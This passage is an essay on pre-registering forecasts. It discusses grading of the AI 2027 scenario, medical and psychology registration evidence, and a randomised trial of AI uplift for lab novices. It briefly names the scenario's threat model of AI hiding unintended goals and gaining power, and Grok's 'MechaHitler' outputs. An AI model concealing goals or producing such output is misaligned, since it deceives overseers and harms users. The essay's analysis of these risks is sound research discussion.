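The AI 2027 team's latest large error was also an underestimate, the opposite of what alarmism would produce. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's report implies. If METR is right, that forecast gets a logarithmic score below −3.2. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people were only now making updates they should have made months before. Six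 weeks earlier, as he noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. But he also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors all put it above 50%.

### What nobody has graded

The grades cover test scores, money, computing power and the speed of research, but not the scenario's catastrophe. That requires AI to acquire goals its makers didn't intend, hide them, and become powerful enough to act on them. A company could reach the predicted revenue on schedule without any of this happening.

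In a comment on the February grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that an AI is aligned until something goes properly wrong. The scenario did make some checkable claims about behaviour, such as that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* lists a possible counterexample, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but leaves open whether it counts because users had partly provoked it. Claims about an AI's hidden goals will be much harder to grade than claims about its public behaviour.

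Sceptics' predictions are also hard to grade. *My AI Predictions for 2027* describes AI 2027 as far off the mark and offers rival predictions for the end of 2027, including that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's report already puts the second prediction in doubt, but people will disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" self-improving, and about what is scary.

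## What pre-registration showed in medicine and in a biology trial

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose how to average their grades for AI 2027 after seeing the outcomes. Pre-registering the method would have prevented that. The best evidence that choosing an analysis beforehand changes results comes from medicine.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure, cholesterol and much else. Suppose the drug does nothing, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one of them does is

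1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Researchers who hope the drug works may then persuade themselves that this measure was the important one all along.

An American law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials from before and after researchers began using the registry. All the trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease and were funded by the same American government institute between 1970 and 2012. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 published in 2000 or later had been.

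Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). However, 12 of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. Later trials might have compared new drugs with good existing ones instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Drug companies had helped to pay for or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have increased the number of favourable results, as should researchers leaving failed trials unpublished. A shortage of good new drugs was unlikely to explain the drop, because nearly all the treatments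 had already done well enough in earlier studies to win approval. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for any new treatment to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. With so few trials and so many changes around 2000, they declined to say that registration caused the drop.

Their list of trials shows another difference, which doesn't explain the drop either. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, judged a treatment by something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than it can prevent deaths or heart attacks. Without these 20 trials, the count is 7 successes out of 14 before 2000 and 1 out of 21 afterwards.

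Twelve of the 25 later trials got their first funding before the 1997 law, so their researchers can't have used the registry at the outset. They registered before publishing, which makes it harder to switch outcomes at the last moment, but they could have changed their plans before registering.

Very large trials also tend to show no benefit, regardless of the registration rules. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

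### Journals that decide before the results

Registration doesn't stop journals from preferring papers with exciting results. Some psychology journals therefore offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the study plan and the journal decides, before the results exist, whether to publish. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

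The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, about 80% would succeed. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right nearly always and run much more sensitive studies. Scheel and colleagues thought the gap was plausibly due to registered reports reducing selective publication and false positives. Psychologists may also choose the format for claims they doubt, which would also lower the 44%.

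Neither comparison randomly assigned researchers to register or not, so the effect of fixing the analysis beforehand could be much smaller than these gaps. Still, both gaps are large and in the direction Kunda's work would predict. They don't show how many researchers knew they were picking the best result. This matters less than usual for readers, because a public plan lets them see a switched outcome whether the researcher is lying or sincere.

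### Testing whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

The claim that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons has strong interests on both sides. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's January 2026 warning that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The main evidence for the claim was that AI models did well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Sceptics thought laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text.

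In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that use harmless materials but resemble steps in making a virus. The scientists who judged the work didn't know who had used AI.

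The primary measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the trial produced many other numbers.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Primary measure, registered before the start |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary measure |
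| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Supporting analysis |
| Steps on which each group did better | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Exploratory |
| Success on a typical task, compared with internet only | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | – | Added afterwards |

Results from a single trial could be used either to alarm people or to reassure them. Someone could report that AI made novices 42% more likely to succeed at a typical task, or that it put them ahead on 21 of 22 steps, or that they did worse with AI than without it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports both that AI gave no significant advantage and that novices using it led on "16 out of 17 steps", apparently because it counts the steps differently.

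Before the trial, the team registered success on all three core tasks as its primary measure, and AI didn't improve it. The other results may still be informative, but each deserves less weight. The gap among regular attenders was statistically significant, but the team compared four secondary tasks in two overlapping sets of people, so there were up to eight chances for a gap to appear by luck. The results for the 21 steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead is counted again at later steps.

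The estimate of 1.42 is probably a better measure of the effect's size than a comparison of four people with five. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks because so few people had completed the core three, and four versions of their statistical model gave broadly similar answers. But they chose this analysis after the registered one had proved uninformative, and the estimate's range includes the possibility of no benefit. Its natural use is as the registered prediction for the next trial.

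### What the team registered and when

Hong and colleagues registered the design before participants started work. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who had used AI. They replaced the planned statistical test because it doesn't work well with so few successes. After the trial ended, they also cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little material to reach it.

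In an ordinary study, changing the pass mark after the work was done would be a reason for caution. Here the people who changed it didn't know which results came from which group, so they couldn't easily have favoured either. The change of test didn't affect the conclusion, because both tests looked only for a benefit from AI and the group with AI did slightly worse.

The trial's funding came partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and partly from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Both had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but neither could dictate it. AI companies might prefer a finding that their products are harmless, while biosecurity funders have some reason to prefer the opposite. A plan that both could see in advance is useful because neither could easily ask for a different primary measure later.

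### The experts who guessed beforehand

People can easily explain away a surprising result by saying they had expected it. Parry, Williams and colleagues made this harder in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by asking 77 people to forecast the trial's results before seeing them. The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates the trial's designers had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

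| Forecaster | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial was too small to measure the effect of AI precisely, but it was large enough to show that most forecasters had overestimated how well novices would do with AI. Their forecast for the internet-only group was less clearly wrong. If the true rate there had been 12%, five or fewer successes would have occurred about 9% of the time.

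Parry and colleagues ranked the superforecasters first and the virologists last, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on whether one scores the predicted success rates or the ratio between them. The virologists greatly overestimated both rates, but their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.33, close to the trial team's later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. A virologist concerned about her reputation could reasonably argue for scoring the ratio, and a superforecaster for scoring the rates, so they needed to debate the choice before the results came in.

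The institute also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Keeping the same estimate may have been reasonable, because the question covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial of novices provides little information about either.

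### What the trial leaves open

With so few successes, the primary result is compatible with anything from AI reducing novices' success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The evidence is therefore far too weak to conclude that AI gives novices no help.

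The models tested are also old, and four new ones came out while the trial was running. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations by the research groups SecureBio and RAND also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models should help more if wrong answers were much of the problem, but they may not if the participants lacked manual skill.

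Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The AI developer Reflection tested whether its new model helped novices write a plan, but not whether the plan would work, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its laboratory trials as at an early stage. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, according to METR, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A repeat of the trial could test the forecasters' median predictions for novices with AI, which were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

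The trial tested novices, so it didn't measure how much AI helps people with training. The team made the task easier than in real life by providing a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, but harder by giving participants only eight weeks and a four-hour lesson in using AI.

Other studies, of work done on a computer, found a different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on written and digital problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Readers can cite whichever figure fits their view, the 4.16 if they are alarmed or the 5.2% if they are sceptical. The registration can't settle that dispute, because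 it fixes the test within one study but doesn't establish which study is closer to the real danger.

### How to pre-register a risk forecast

A forecaster can't rerun events, but she can fix in advance how others should judge her forecast. The 2028 outbreak question, for example, already has thresholds for deaths and damage. She would also need to specify whether the outbreak must begin in 2028 or reach 100,000 deaths by then, and the date on which someone will do the count.

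Next, she should name the people who will decide whether humans caused an outbreak, since that may be disputed for years, as Rees and Pinker found. She should also say what happens if they can't decide. Cancelling the question in that case would favour forecasters who gave low odds, because an outbreak of unknown origin would never count against them.

The scoring rule matters too, although no rule will reveal much on this question. If one forecaster says 0.3%, another says 1%, and 2028 passes without such an outbreak, their logarithmic scores will be −0.003 and −0.010, which barely differ. They should therefore also register forecasts of nearer events on which they disagree more, such as the next laboratory trial, and the rule should specify how to combine those questions. Parry and colleagues defined the most accurate forecasters as the top 20% and admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary.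 They had tried others before settling on it, a choice that registration would have fixed in advance.

Last, she should say which result would change her mind, and by how much. The median forecaster in the survey would have raised the 0.3% to 0.7% if a new trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Suppose she gives that result a 10% chance. To be consistent, she must also agree to lower her estimate if it doesn't happen, to

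(0.3% − 0.1 × 0.7%) / 0.9 ≈ 0.26%.

This part of the registration is the most useful against motivated reasoning. A forecaster who wants the danger to be high will readily promise to raise her estimate after bad news, but she may find it harder to promise to lower it slightly after good news. Readers can later check whether she lowered it.

A forecaster who pre-registers can still choose a slanted question. Someone who wants AI to look dangerous can register a forecast about written tests, while one who wants it to look safe can register a forecast about novices completing a full sequence of laboratory tasks in eight weeks. Both could have excellent scores. Having people who disagree choose the questions together would help, though the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed how hard it is to find questions that matter to both sides and resolve soon.

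Registration doesn't improve a guess, either. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance of the 2028 outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. The chance depends largely on how many people want to cause an outbreak and how often laboratories have accidents, and the trial measured neither. Even if Ord had registered his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with perfect wording, Thorstad could still have asked where it came from.

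When someone registers a forecast about extinction or the year 2120, others can soon check only whether the forecaster keeps a promise to revise it. Ord could list results that would lead him to lower his 1 in 30 estimate within five years, and give the new figure for each. Thorstad could do the same for results that would raise his much lower estimate.
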